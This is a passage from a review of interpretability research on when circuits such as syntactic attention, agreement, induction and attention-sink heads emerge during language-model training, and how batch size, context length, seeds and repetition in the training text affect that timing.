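Syntactic attention could come first without being needed for grammar. To test this, Chen and colleagues changed what BERT was trained to minimise:

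new loss = usual loss + λ × the sum of attention between grammatically related words

For each related pair, the sum uses the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 updates, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
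| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The 7-point drop in accuracy suggests that it helps, but a model with 67% accuracy still does much better than chance. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop, because rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss more than penalising it did, yet left accuracy unchanged. However, the penalty discourages any head from linking related words, so the experiment can't show whether the model needs specialised heads or just some way to move information between those words. Across random seeds, the strength of syntactic attention also didn't predict how well a model did on grammar.

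After a brief penalty, the spike in syntactic attention came earlier and was larger, but a long penalty prevented the spike even after the penalty ended. The penalised models had a different sudden improvement at around 6,000 updates, and models released from the penalty during that change turned out worst. In BERT, then, the timing of the syntactic transition depends partly on what the model has already learned, not only on the number of tokens it has seen. Chen and colleagues used only one model size.

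### Batch size moves the transition

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) looked for the same structure in models that read from left to right. In the Pythia models they tested (70M, 160M and 410M), syntactic attention crossed their threshold at around 0.5 billion tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose suddenly just after. Induction heads appeared later, between 1 and 2 billion tokens, when the models' use of long contexts improved most.

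Aoyama and Wilcox also trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes. In a two-layer model with a batch size of 4 and 1,024 tokens per sequence, syntactic attention rose between 16 and 64 million tokens. At that batch size, 64 million tokens is about 15,600 updates, while Pythia reached its transition by update 256. The small model needed about an eighth as many tokens as Pythia but about sixty times as many updates. The two also differ in size and training data, but the timing changed with batch size among the GPT-2 models as well, and they conclude that it depends on updates as well as tokens. Aoyama and colleagues later fitted a formula for this effect, but only for induction heads.

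The order of events was less clear in the small GPT-2 model than in Pythia. Its grammar scores improved from 4 million tokens to 1 billion, except for a pause between 32 and 64 million. Syntactic attention appeared around the pause, after part of the improvement. Penalising syntactic attention still lowered BLiMP scores after the point where the transition would normally happen, and a stronger penalty lowered them more. This extends the result from BERT to a model that predicts the next token.

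Aoyama and Wilcox mainly studied how well a model's predictions match human reading times. Earlier work had found that Pythia models of every size match them best at around 2 billion tokens, which suggested that this amount of text was special. Aoyama and Wilcox compared Pythia with their own models and found that, in three of four sets of reading data, the best match came at very different token counts but close to each model's transition. The timing shared by Pythia models of all sizes was therefore partly a result of how EleutherAI trained them, and the same could be true of the shared timing for subject-verb agreement.

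### What this means for model size

These are the main dates for grammar in Pythia:

| Token count | Update | Change | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 64 | Agreement accuracy still near chance | 1.0B |
| 0.54 billion | 256 | Syntactic attention has appeared | 70M, 160M, 410M |
| 1.07 billion | 512 | A first step in agreement accuracy, probably from easier cases | 1.0B |
| 4.19 billion | 2,000 | Agreement accuracy above 90% | 1.0B |

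The best comparison across model sizes is for syntactic attention, which appeared at about the same token count in three models that differ sixfold in parameters. The checkpoint spacing could still hide a nearly twofold difference in timing. The larger models also have more heads that could come to follow grammar but train with lower learning rates, and these two differences bias the comparison in opposite directions.

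Syntactic attention is distinct from subject-verb agreement. The heads that follow grammatical relations may contribute little to the MLP-heavy agreement circuit that Tigges and colleagues found, and BLiMP covers many kinds of grammar. The evidence on whether model size changes when agreement appears is their performance curves for models from 70M to 12B parameters, with no fitted date for any model. The curves make a very large effect of size on timing unlikely but can't rule out a twofold or threefold one. They also can't show that agreement would still appear at similar token counts if developers chose a different batch size for each model.

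## The same circuits with other seeds, training data and architectures

Most of the evidence on timing so far comes from a single training run of each Pythia model, all using the same data and schedule. Researchers have tested whether the timing holds more widely by repeating the Pythia runs with other random seeds and by looking for the same mechanisms in other model families. Timing varies little across the repeated runs, but they all use Pythia's schedule. The other families match Pythia more closely in the order of events than in their timing.

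### Ten runs of each small Pythia model

The largest set of repeated runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It added nine models to the original Pythia model at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, for ten per size. Every new run kept Pythia's batch size, learning-rate schedule and checkpoint steps, but started from different weights and grouped the Pile into different batches.

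One study of models at five sizes, with several seeds per size, did not look for circuits but measured accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. It also trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read information such as a word's part of speech from the model's internal vectors. At all five sizes, both scores begin to improve around update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and the probe scores mostly level off around update 10,000. This timing is similar across seeds, but the models' answers vary more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same size agree on individual benchmark questions at about 0.7 around update 1,000 and about 0.5 later. The early figure may be inflated, because untrained models could all be choosing the same wrong answers.

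Van der Wal and colleagues connect update 1,000 with the formation of induction heads and conclude that core functions emerge at a consistent stage, whatever the model size or seed. They base this connection on earlier papers and didn't score any heads themselves. Their benchmark tests around this stage are also far apart, at updates 1,000, 3,000 and then 13,000, so the accuracy curves would barely show a factor-of-two difference in when two runs started improving.

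Another of their measures gives a less tidy picture. They summarised each checkpoint's weights with a few statistics, such as their overall size, and fitted a statistical model that divides each run into five states. The first change of state comes at these average updates:

| Model | First change of state (update) | Spread across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | ±700 |
| 31M | 7,000 | ±700 |
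| 70M | 6,000 | ±600 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 0 |
| 410M | 18,000 | ±22,600 |

There's no steady trend with model size, and the 410M runs vary widely, even though the averages leave out two unstable ones. Nobody has connected these states to particular circuits, so we can infer little about induction or agreement from the dates. The dates do show that runs that look consistent by one measure can look quite different by another.

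Running more seeds can't rule out the shared learning-rate schedule as the cause of the agreement, and the probes give some reason to suspect it. The probes change fastest between checkpoints at around update 2,000, soon after the warm-up ends, and then change more slowly as the learning rate falls.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested subject-verb agreement in the ten repeated 410M runs and the 1.0B model, using sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet". A pair of openings counts as correct only if the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "key", and the reverse after "keys". At update 512, every model gave singular verbs the higher probability whatever the subject, so all got less than 2% of pairs right. At update 2,000, the 410M runs scored between 88.5% and 100%, and the 1.0B model scored 99%.

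Agreement across a distracting noun emerged between 1.07 and 4.19 billion tokens in all eleven runs, usually in the second half of that range. These include the two unstable 410M runs, because their sudden loss spikes came much later in training. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their own configurations with three seeds each and found that the emergence points hardly changed between seeds. The random seed seems to have little effect on when early circuits form, at least when everything else stays the same.

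### Previous-token heads start earlier in larger models

Repeated runs can also reveal an effect of model size that is too small to trust in a single run. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott studied previous-token heads, which supply the first half of the induction circuit, in nine seeds each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models. He ran the models on ten English stories and tracked the highest previous-token score in each model.

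The highest score starts to rise around update 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A curve fitted to all the runs together puts the onset between updates 512 and 2,000. The average correlation between the curves of two runs is 0.99 when the models are the same size and 0.95 when they differ in size. But any two curves that stay flat for hundreds of updates and then rise will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later, so these figures don't rule out an effect of size.

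Trott tested for one by regressing three features of each curve on the logarithm of the number of parameters:

| Feature | How it was calculated | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Earliest update at which the score rises faster than a threshold, averaged over many thresholds | −0.18 (0.05) |
| Slope | Average rise in the score per unit of log update | 0.01 (0.003) |
| Peak | Highest score at any checkpoint | 0.07 (0.01) |

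Larger models start earlier, rise more steeply and reach a higher peak, and all three effects are statistically significant. This counts against the claim that size makes no difference.

An onset coefficient of −0.18 makes sense only if onset is also on a logarithmic scale, so that onset is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.18. The 410M model has 29 times as many parameters as the 14M model, so onset comes about 1.8 times later in the smallest model (29^0.18 ≈ 1.8). That difference is smaller than the gap between two early Pythia checkpoints and would probably be too small to detect with a single run per size. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues to the largest model, but if it did, onset would come about 2.5 times earlier in the 12B model than in the 70M model.

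Two features of the method may exaggerate the effect. Taking the highest score in each model favours models with more heads, as it does for name-mover heads, and the 410M model has 384 heads while the 14M model has 24. The definition of onset also uses a fixed threshold for steepness. If two curves have the same shape, the taller one is steeper throughout and passes the threshold sooner, so some of the earlier onset could be a side effect of the higher peak.

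Pythia's lower learning rates for larger models could bias the result the other way, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than 1.8 times. The effect is very unlikely to be close to proportional to size, which would make the onset 29 times earlier in the 410M model.

Previous-token heads form at the same time across seeds, but not always in the same layer. In the 14M model, the strongest one is in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for heads that help disambiguate words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In all nine seeds of the 14M model, attention from the ambiguous word to the clarifying word changed most between updates 1,000 and 2,000, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest. The clarifying word always came directly before the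 ambiguous one, so a plain previous-token head would score highly. The two studies may well have found many of the same heads, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

### Induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE

Repeating Pythia's training can't show whether circuits appear at the same points in other models. In a single-author preprint, Xu compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. According to Xu, Pythia was trained on the Pile and the other two on DCLM. Xu's main rule dates the induction circuit to the first checkpoint where at least three heads have an induction selectivity above 50, the same threshold used for head L4H4 in Pythia 1B.

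| Event (billions of tokens) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last sampled checkpoint before three heads pass | 1.07 | 10 | none |
| First sampled checkpoint where three heads pass | 6.29 | 23 | 20 |
| Two thirds of the final model's induction heads pass | 6.29 | 10 | 41 |
| All of the final model's induction heads pass | 80 | 3,048 | 1,677 |

The dates in the second row (roughly 6, 23 and 20 billion tokens) are upper bounds, because the third head could have passed the threshold at any time since the previous checkpoint. OLMoE has no earlier public checkpoint, so its date has no lower bound.

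Xu skipped some of Pythia's public checkpoints, but even the full set is too sparse between updates 1,000 and 10,000 to follow the formation of induction heads, according to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). That paper trained its own 14M model and saved it every 100 updates.

The intervals for Pythia and OLMo don't overlap, so by the three-head rule OLMo was slower, by a factor of at least 1.6. Some of this difference comes from requiring three heads. One of the three induction heads in the final OLMo model was already above the threshold at 2 billion tokens, the earliest public checkpoint, and Pythia 1B also had a strong induction head by 2.1 billion. The first strong head could therefore have formed at the same token count in both. OLMo was slower to add more, never had more than a few, and ended training with only three above the threshold.

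The cause of the delay is also unclear. Xu treats the comparison between Pythia and OLMo as a test of the training data, and the comparison between OLMo and OLMoE as a test of the architecture, but the models differ in other ways too. OLMo has twice as many attention heads as Pythia 1B, uses a different transformer design and trained on ten times as many tokens. OLMoE processed about 4 million tokens per update, twice as many as OLMo, so at 20 billion tokens it had received only half as many updates. Each model also had only one training run.

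Head replacement also makes it unreliable to date a circuit by working backwards from the finished model. Of the induction heads that passed Xu's threshold either when the circuit first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both times (33% in Pythia and OLMo, 29% in OLMoE). The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while one of Pythia's final heads was absent at first and later reached 113. Waiting for all the final heads would date Pythia's circuit to 80 billion tokens and OLMo's to the last checkpoint, long after the models could do induction. Removing Pythia's fading heads lowered its accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first appeared but had no noticeable effect at the end, so other heads had taken over. In OLMoE, however, one early head became a duplicate-token head and still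 contributed to induction, which the selectivity score can't detect. Yao and colleagues found similar replacement for agreement. Pythia 1B relied on two heads in layer 15 at update 2,000 and mainly on a layer 13 head from update 18,000, and none of their eleven models had the same top three heads at update 2,000 and at the end. Accuracy stayed high throughout, so following only the final heads would date the agreement circuit too late.

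### Heads that attend to the first token

Many heads in trained models give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call these attention sinks. They aren't part of the four circuits, but they are a useful comparison because they form at very different times in different models. Xu counted a head as a first-token head if it gave the first token more than 30 times its baseline attention.

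| Token count (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | – | – |
| 20 to 23 | 30% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 46% | – | – |
| 104 to 117 | – | 7% | 42% |
| 264 | – | 70% | – |
| 300 | 58% (end) | – | – |
| 419 | – | – | 51% |
| 1,350 to 1,677 | – | 81% | 72% |
| 3,048 | – | 81% (end) | – |
| 5,117 | – | – | 76% (end) |

The share of first-token heads jumps from 7% to 70% between two of the sampled checkpoints in OLMo, but rises gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. Xu reports that OLMo and OLMoE share a corpus, and concludes from their different curves that the architecture affects the shape of the change.

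OLMo changed more suddenly than OLMoE, but the difference is one of degree. The interval in which OLMo changed lasts 147 billion tokens, which is about half of Pythia's entire run and much longer than induction heads take to form. OLMoE's share rose from 3.5% to 42% over a fivefold increase in tokens, which is also fairly quick. The fixed threshold could also have made the jump in OLMo look sharper.

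In OLMo, the shift to first-token heads happened somewhere between 117 and 264 billion tokens, but three strong induction heads were present by 23 billion. In OLMoE, first-token heads did not make up half of all heads until 419 billion tokens, while the induction heads were present by 20 billion. Induction heads can therefore form early even when the timing of another widespread attention pattern shifts by hundreds of billions of tokens. In Pythia 1B, first-token heads and the three induction heads first appeared at the same sampled checkpoint, so their order is unclear.

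Training settings also affect the timing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that in small models trained on 5 billion tokens of the Pile, attention to the first token emerged between updates 1,000 and 2,000. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened it, even with more updates to compensate. If induction and previous-token heads respond the same way, Pythia's lower learning rates for larger models hide some of the advantage of size.

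### Similar phases of behaviour, at different times

Head scores can't date a circuit in a model that has no attention heads, but researchers can compare any two language models by their predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this at about 1,400 checkpoints from three groups of models:

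- the Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters, including the repeated runs of the smaller ones
- GPT-2 models with 117 million and 345 million parameters, trained on a different corpus called OpenWebText
- 18 new models, also trained on OpenWebText, with six seeds for each of three architectures: the Pythia transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network)

The new models had between 130 and 169 million parameters. For each seed, all three architectures processed the same text in the same order.

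At every checkpoint, the researchers took the probability the model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences, and fitted this equation:

log probability of the word ≈ a + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity

The frequency is how common the word is in the training corpus. The 5-gram probability is how likely it is to follow the previous four words, going by counts in the corpus. The similarity is how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how far each factor accounts for the model's predictions, and they change in the same order in every model:

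1. The weights on frequency and similarity rise from near zero, while the weight on 5-gram probability stays flat or falls slightly.
2. The weight on frequency falls, and the weight on 5-gram probability rises sharply.
3. All the weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

When the weight on frequency is highest, the equation explains between 86% and 98% of the variation in the model's predictions. The predictions of the three new architectures had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another at every checkpoint from update 80 onwards. Different seeds gave almost the same curves.

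These phases aren't circuits, and the Mamba and RWKV models trained on only about 2 billion tokens, roughly the point at which Pythia's induction heads start to form. Still, the result suggests that the order of learning might be general. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that heads which copy sequences from the context, including induction heads, appear only after a model has learned common sequences from its training data. If that holds widely, induction heads would always form after that stage, though not necessarily after the same number of training tokens.

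The timing of the phases does vary, and model size doesn't affect it consistently. Larger Pythia models generally enter the phases earlier than smaller ones, as with previous-token heads, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes enters them later. Two sizes are weak evidence of a general trend in the other direction, but they make Pythia's pattern a poor basis for a rule about all language models.

Token count doesn't explain the differences between families either. The models trained on OpenWebText processed about 0.5 million tokens per update, a quarter of Pythia's 2.1 million. They would need four times as many updates as Pythia to reach each phase if the number of tokens set the timing, and the same number if the number of updates did. They generally needed fewer updates than Pythia, and so less than a quarter of the tokens. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because one of the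 early groups has the same architecture as Pythia and is about the size of Pythia's 160M model. The difference in timing must come largely from the text, the batch size or other training settings.

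## Training runs that vary batch size, context length and repetition

Released checkpoints can't separate the effects of model size, batch size and text, so Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models and changed one setting at a time. They found that batch size and context size predict when induction heads start to form, and that adding model size doesn't improve the prediction. Induction heads therefore start to form after the same number of tokens in models of different sizes only if the batch and context sizes also match. Their data don't rule out a model-size effect of nearly a factor of two in either direction.

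### The runs

The new models are GPT-2-style transformers with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters and 2, 12 and 24 layers, respectively. Each trained for one pass over 1 billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 corpus. All used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, with a warm-up over the first 1% of the run.

Aoyama and colleagues varied batch size and context size separately because training every combination would have taken too much compute. They trained the 50M model with batch sizes from 4 to 512 at a context size of 1,024 tokens, and with context sizes from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16. They trained each of the two larger models in seven configurations. They dated the formation of induction heads to the first knot in the prefix-matching curve, where the score starts to rise.

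With larger batches or longer contexts, the emergence point came after fewer updates but more tokens. Both relationships were perfectly monotonic. Longer contexts also made the rise steeper, whereas batch size had no clear effect. In models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no head beat chance.

### From the runs to a formula

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a regression to 35 models: 15 runs of the 50M model (without the three that failed to form induction heads), 14 runs of the larger two, and six Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B. With U for the number of updates at the emergence point, B for batch size and C for context size, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

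ln U = 13.26 − 0.37 ln B − 0.62 ln C

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the number of updates:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The token count N is U × B × C, so multiplying by B and C adds 1 to each exponent:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Aoyama and colleagues call U × B^0.37 × C^0.62 "token-weighted updates" and claim that induction heads start to form at the same value of this quantity in every model.

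Neither the number of tokens nor the number of updates alone explains the timing. Both exponents in the formula for U would be 1 if tokens alone set the timing, because doubling the batch size would halve the updates needed, and 0 if updates alone did. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.29 to 0.45 for batch size and 0.47 to 0.76 for context size. Doubling the batch size cuts the updates needed by about 23% and raises the tokens needed by about 55%. Doubling the context size cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 31%.

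This revises the weak conclusion that token count was the better predictor, which came from comparing the small models of Olsson and colleagues with the one that Hoogland and colleagues trained.

### How much room is left for model size

Aoyama and colleagues first included the number of parameters in the regression. Its coefficient was −0.003, with a p-value of 0.97, so they dropped it and concluded that the emergence point is "agnostic to model size".

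The confidence interval for that coefficient runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model 100 times larger could need anywhere from 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates. The data rule out a large effect of size but not a modest one. They are also compatible with Trott's result for previous-token heads, which started about 1.8 times earlier in Pythia 410M than in Pythia 14M. His coefficient of −0.18 lies just outside this interval, but it has its own margin of error and describes a different kind of head.

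One reason the regression might understate the effect of size is the learning rate. The GPT-2 models all had the same peak rate, so they are a fair test of size, but they cover only a sevenfold range of sizes. Almost all of the remaining range comes from Pythia, where Biderman and colleagues gave larger models lower peak rates, which could hide an advantage of being larger. The regression has no term for the learning rate, and Aoyama and colleagues don't report a separate size coefficient for the GPT-2 models.

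The other reason is the gaps between Pythia's early checkpoints. Because of these gaps, models whose true emergence points differ by up to a factor of two could have similar knots, which would pull the size coefficient towards zero.

The models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 140, or just over two orders of magnitude, though the paper describes the range as more than three. The number of tokens per update varies by a factor of about 4,000, not the five orders of magnitude the paper gives.

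### How well the formula fits

Predicted and observed token counts at the emergence point have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates how well the formula predicts emergence, because both counts are multiples of the tokens per update (B × C), which the experimenters chose. Guessing 2,000 updates for every run and multiplying by B × C would also give a strong correlation.

Aoyama and colleagues also used cross-validation, which is a better test. They divided the 35 models into five groups of seven and predicted the number of updates for each group from a regression fitted to the other four. The R² scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the group's average, were 0.77, 0.90, 0.93, 0.83 and 0.82, which is good for a formula with two inputs. Including model size barely changed them. However, most or all of the Pythia models were probably in the fitted data each time, so the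 cross-validation doesn't test how well the GPT-2 runs alone would predict Pythia.

In the six configurations that they repeated with other random seeds, the emergence points had a standard deviation of between 2% and 16%. The table converts the averages over three seeds, which the paper gives as logarithms, and compares them with the formula. (These and later calculations use the paper's unrounded coefficients: 13.2630, −0.3689 and −0.6155.)

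| Batch size × context size | Observed updates | Observed tokens | Updates from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16,000 |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 6,800 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 2,900 |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 1,900 |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 1,350 |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 810 |

Across these six configurations, the emergence point varies by a factor of 25 in updates and 20 in tokens. The formula's prediction is within about 40% of the observed number in every case, which is a small error compared with that range.

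The formula overestimates the effect of large contexts and batches, though. Going from a context of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates needed by only 11%, when the formula gives 35%. Going from a batch size of 128 to 512 reduced it by 16% instead of 40%. The benefit of more tokens per update seems to run out. Aoyama and colleagues observed this for batch sizes above 128, and they suspect that once each update is based on enough text to point in nearly the right direction, more text barely improves it. They suggest that longer contexts also make the right earlier token harder to find, and that this eventually outweighs the benefits. This would fit with *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), in which longer contexts delayed learning on an artificial recall task. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may apply only before these effects dominate.

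Hoogland and colleagues' model is a harder test of the formula because it wasn't part of the regression. For its batch and context sizes, the formula predicts about 1,500 updates, or 0.15 billion tokens, but its induction heads didn't start to form until about update 8,500, more than five times later. The model was much smaller than those in the regression, had no MLPs and used a smaller vocabulary. Aoyama and colleagues say that changing the vocabulary size would probably shift the emergence point, and the learning rate may matter too. The formula's constant therefore doesn't apply to all models, though its exponents might.

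### Two worked cases

These two cases are arithmetic from the fitted coefficients, not measurements.

Pythia has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048:

1. ln U = 13.2630 − 0.3689 × 6.931 − 0.6155 × 7.625 = 6.013
2. U = e^6.013, or about 410 updates
3. N = 410 × 2,097,152, or about 0.86 billion tokens

A small run might have a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024:

1. ln U = 13.2630 − 0.3689 × 2.773 − 0.6155 × 6.931 = 7.974
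2. U = e^7.974, or about 2,900 updates
3. N = 2,900 × 16,384, or about 48 million tokens

The small run needs seven times as many updates as Pythia but only an eighteenth of the tokens. Neither calculation uses model size. If two research groups trained the same 1-billion-parameter model, one with each configuration, the group using the small run's settings would report that induction heads appear after 48 million tokens, and the group using Pythia's would report 860 million.

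The similar timing across Pythia sizes could therefore come from the uniform batch size. With a GPT-3-style batch, an eighth as large, the 70M model would by the formula form induction heads after about 880 updates, or 0.23 billion tokens, just over a quarter of Pythia's 0.86 billion. If a model family used smaller batches for its smaller models, induction heads would form after fewer tokens in those models, and someone comparing only token counts could mistake the difference for an effect of model size.

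The choice of score also matters. Aoyama and colleagues repeated the regression with logit attribution and their two measures of whole-model recall. The size coefficients come from the regressions that include model size, and the last two columns are calculated from those that don't.

| Score | Batch exponent | Context exponent | Size coefficient (p-value) | Pythia case (tokens) | Small case (tokens) |
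|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | −0.37 | −0.62 | −0.003 (0.97) | 0.86 billion | 48 million |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | −0.65 | −0.007 (0.92) | 0.89 billion | 52 million |
| Recall, accuracy | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.015 (0.86) | 0.95 billion | 151 million |
| Recall, mean rank | −0.49 | −0.47 | 0.130 (0.19) | 0.68 billion | 56 million |

Pythia's emergence point falls between 0.68 and 0.95 billion tokens on all four scores. In the small case, recall accuracy starts to rise about three times later than the prefix-matching score. The mean-rank result is weak evidence that larger models might take slightly longer.

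### Why 0.86 billion can agree with 2 billion

Tigges and colleagues reported that induction heads emerge in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the formula predicts. Both figures can be correct, for three reasons.

The knot marks the start of the rise, and other dating rules give later points. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox) uses a threshold that places the transition at about 2 billion tokens for Pythia and 64 million for small GPT-2 models. If those small models were trained with the batch size of 4 that the paper uses elsewhere, the formula puts the start of the rise at 20 million tokens. In both cases, the threshold date is two to three times later than the start of the rise.

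Tigges and colleagues plotted summed scores, which also keep rising as more heads join the circuit, whereas Aoyama and colleagues tracked only the best head.

Update 410 falls between Pythia's released checkpoints at updates 256 and 512. If a head's score started to rise at update 410 and climbed steadily for 600 updates, it would reach 17% of its final value at update 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and 98% at update 1,000 (2.10 billion tokens). The checkpoints of Pythia 1.0B broadly fit this pattern, with almost no sign of the head at update 512 and a fully formed head at update 1,000.

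The checkpoints can't confirm the figure of 0.86 billion. If larger updates stop helping, as the seed experiments suggest, the emergence point might stay near 800 updates, which in Pythia would be 1.7 billion tokens. The formula was fitted partly to the six Pythia models, so an error that large is less likely, but their emergence points are estimates between widely spaced checkpoints. Refitting the formula to the six repeated configurations, which include no Pythia models, gives an average batch exponent of −0.47 and lowers the estimate to about 330 updates, or 0.69 billion tokens.

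### Repetition makes the rise steeper

Induction helps only when text repeats itself, which ordinary text often does. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that a model could predict 31.7% of the training tokens (13.2 billion of 41.7 billion) by finding an earlier copy of the preceding token and repeating what came next. The paper then trained a model, HAPAX, without counting its loss on those tokens, which reduces the pressure to learn induction while leaving the text unchanged.

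Aoyama and colleagues instead varied the amount of repetition in the training text, keeping batch size and context size fixed. They cut the text into 64-token chunks and set the share containing at least one repeated pair of tokens (A B, then A B again later) at values from 30% to 100%. They did this by selecting natural chunks, because inserting or deleting pairs would have broken the grammar.

More repetition led to a steeper rise (a rank correlation of 0.93) and stronger induction heads by the end of training. At 30% repetition, no induction heads formed. The emergence point didn't change significantly, so Aoyama and colleagues concluded that tokens per update determine when induction heads start to form and repetition determines how fast they form. This is plausible because context size affects both, and longer contexts contain more repeated pairs.

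The evidence that repetition doesn't affect the emergence point is weak. The rank correlation between the two was −0.64 across only seven runs (p = 0.12), which suggests that more repetition might make emergence slightly earlier. Chunks without any repeated pair may also be unusual text, with fewer names and lists, for example. Masking the loss as in HAPAX avoids that problem, because both models receive the same text.

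### A boundary below which induction heads don't form

To find out how much repetition a model needs, Aoyama and colleagues split it into two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already appeared in it.
- Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before.

In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", with each word as a token, three of the nine tokens are repeats ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is 0.33. Only one of those three, the last "the", starts a pair that appeared earlier ("the cat"), so the reliability is also 0.33.

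They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC100, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and 64-token sequences. The first half of each sequence contained no repeated tokens, and the second half followed the chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

Induction heads formed only above a boundary in the frequency and reliability of repetition, and reliability mattered more. They never formed at a reliability of 0.1, however often tokens were repeated, but at a frequency of 0.1 they formed once reliability reached 0.3. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads. This makes sense, because a copying rule that is wrong 90%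 of the time predicts text poorly.

They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best prefix-matching score in each model:

score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln F + 1.251 ln R + 2.322))

Here F is frequency, R is reliability, and σ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 when the part inside the inner brackets is zero, which gives the boundary:

R = 0.156 × F^(−0.378)

Induction heads generally require a reliability of about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.89 at 0.01. The boundary is gradual, so weaker induction heads can form somewhat below it.

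The formula for the boundary doesn't transfer to natural text. With the GPT-2 tokenizer, CC100 sequences of 1,024 tokens have an average frequency of 0.46 and an average reliability of 0.14. The boundary at that frequency is a reliability of 0.21, so induction heads should be weak, but models trained on this text formed them. The gap is wider for 64-token sequences, where the average reliability is 0.07 and the boundary is 0.30. One likely reason is that repetition varies between natural sequences. At 64 tokens, reliability has a standard deviation of 0.09 between sequences, so copying helps much more in some sequences than the average suggests. The artificial text was designed without this variation.

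The difference in repetition between corpora also matters for comparing the GPT-2 models with Pythia. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, the Pile has a frequency of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.54 with the same tokenizer, so its repeats are almost four times as reliable as those of CC100. One formula covers both sets of models, but this doesn't rule out an effect of repetition on the emergence point. Only the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, and only they used a batch size of 1,024, so an effect of the text could appear in the regression as an effect of batch size.

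Repetition alone was not enough for induction heads to form in a further experiment by Aoyama and colleagues, who generated text from nine artificial languages. The languages differed in whether each token depended on the previous one, whether tokens fell into categories with similar behaviour, and how common the most common tokens were. When each token was independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with a frequency and reliability of 0.9. When tokens did depend on each other, induction heads always formed if frequency and reliability were both 0.9 and never formed if both were 0.1. The other properties mattered only near the boundary between forming and not forming. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed in just one language, which had categories and a Zipfian distribution, where a few tokens are very common and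 most are rare, as in real languages.

Whether models trained on independent tokens show induction-like behaviour depends on the score. Logit attribution and both measures of recall detected it in some of these models when repetition was high. Enforcing the repetition also makes the training tokens depend on one another, so these languages weren't a clean test of independence.

### Earlier isn't always better

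Aoyama and colleagues compared when induction heads formed in each model with the model's final loss on text it hadn't trained on. They gave every model this text in chunks of 64 tokens to avoid favouring models with long contexts. With a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads form after fewer updates and lowered the final loss. Above 64, the number of updates kept falling, but the final loss rose. Varying the context size produced a similar V-shaped curve.

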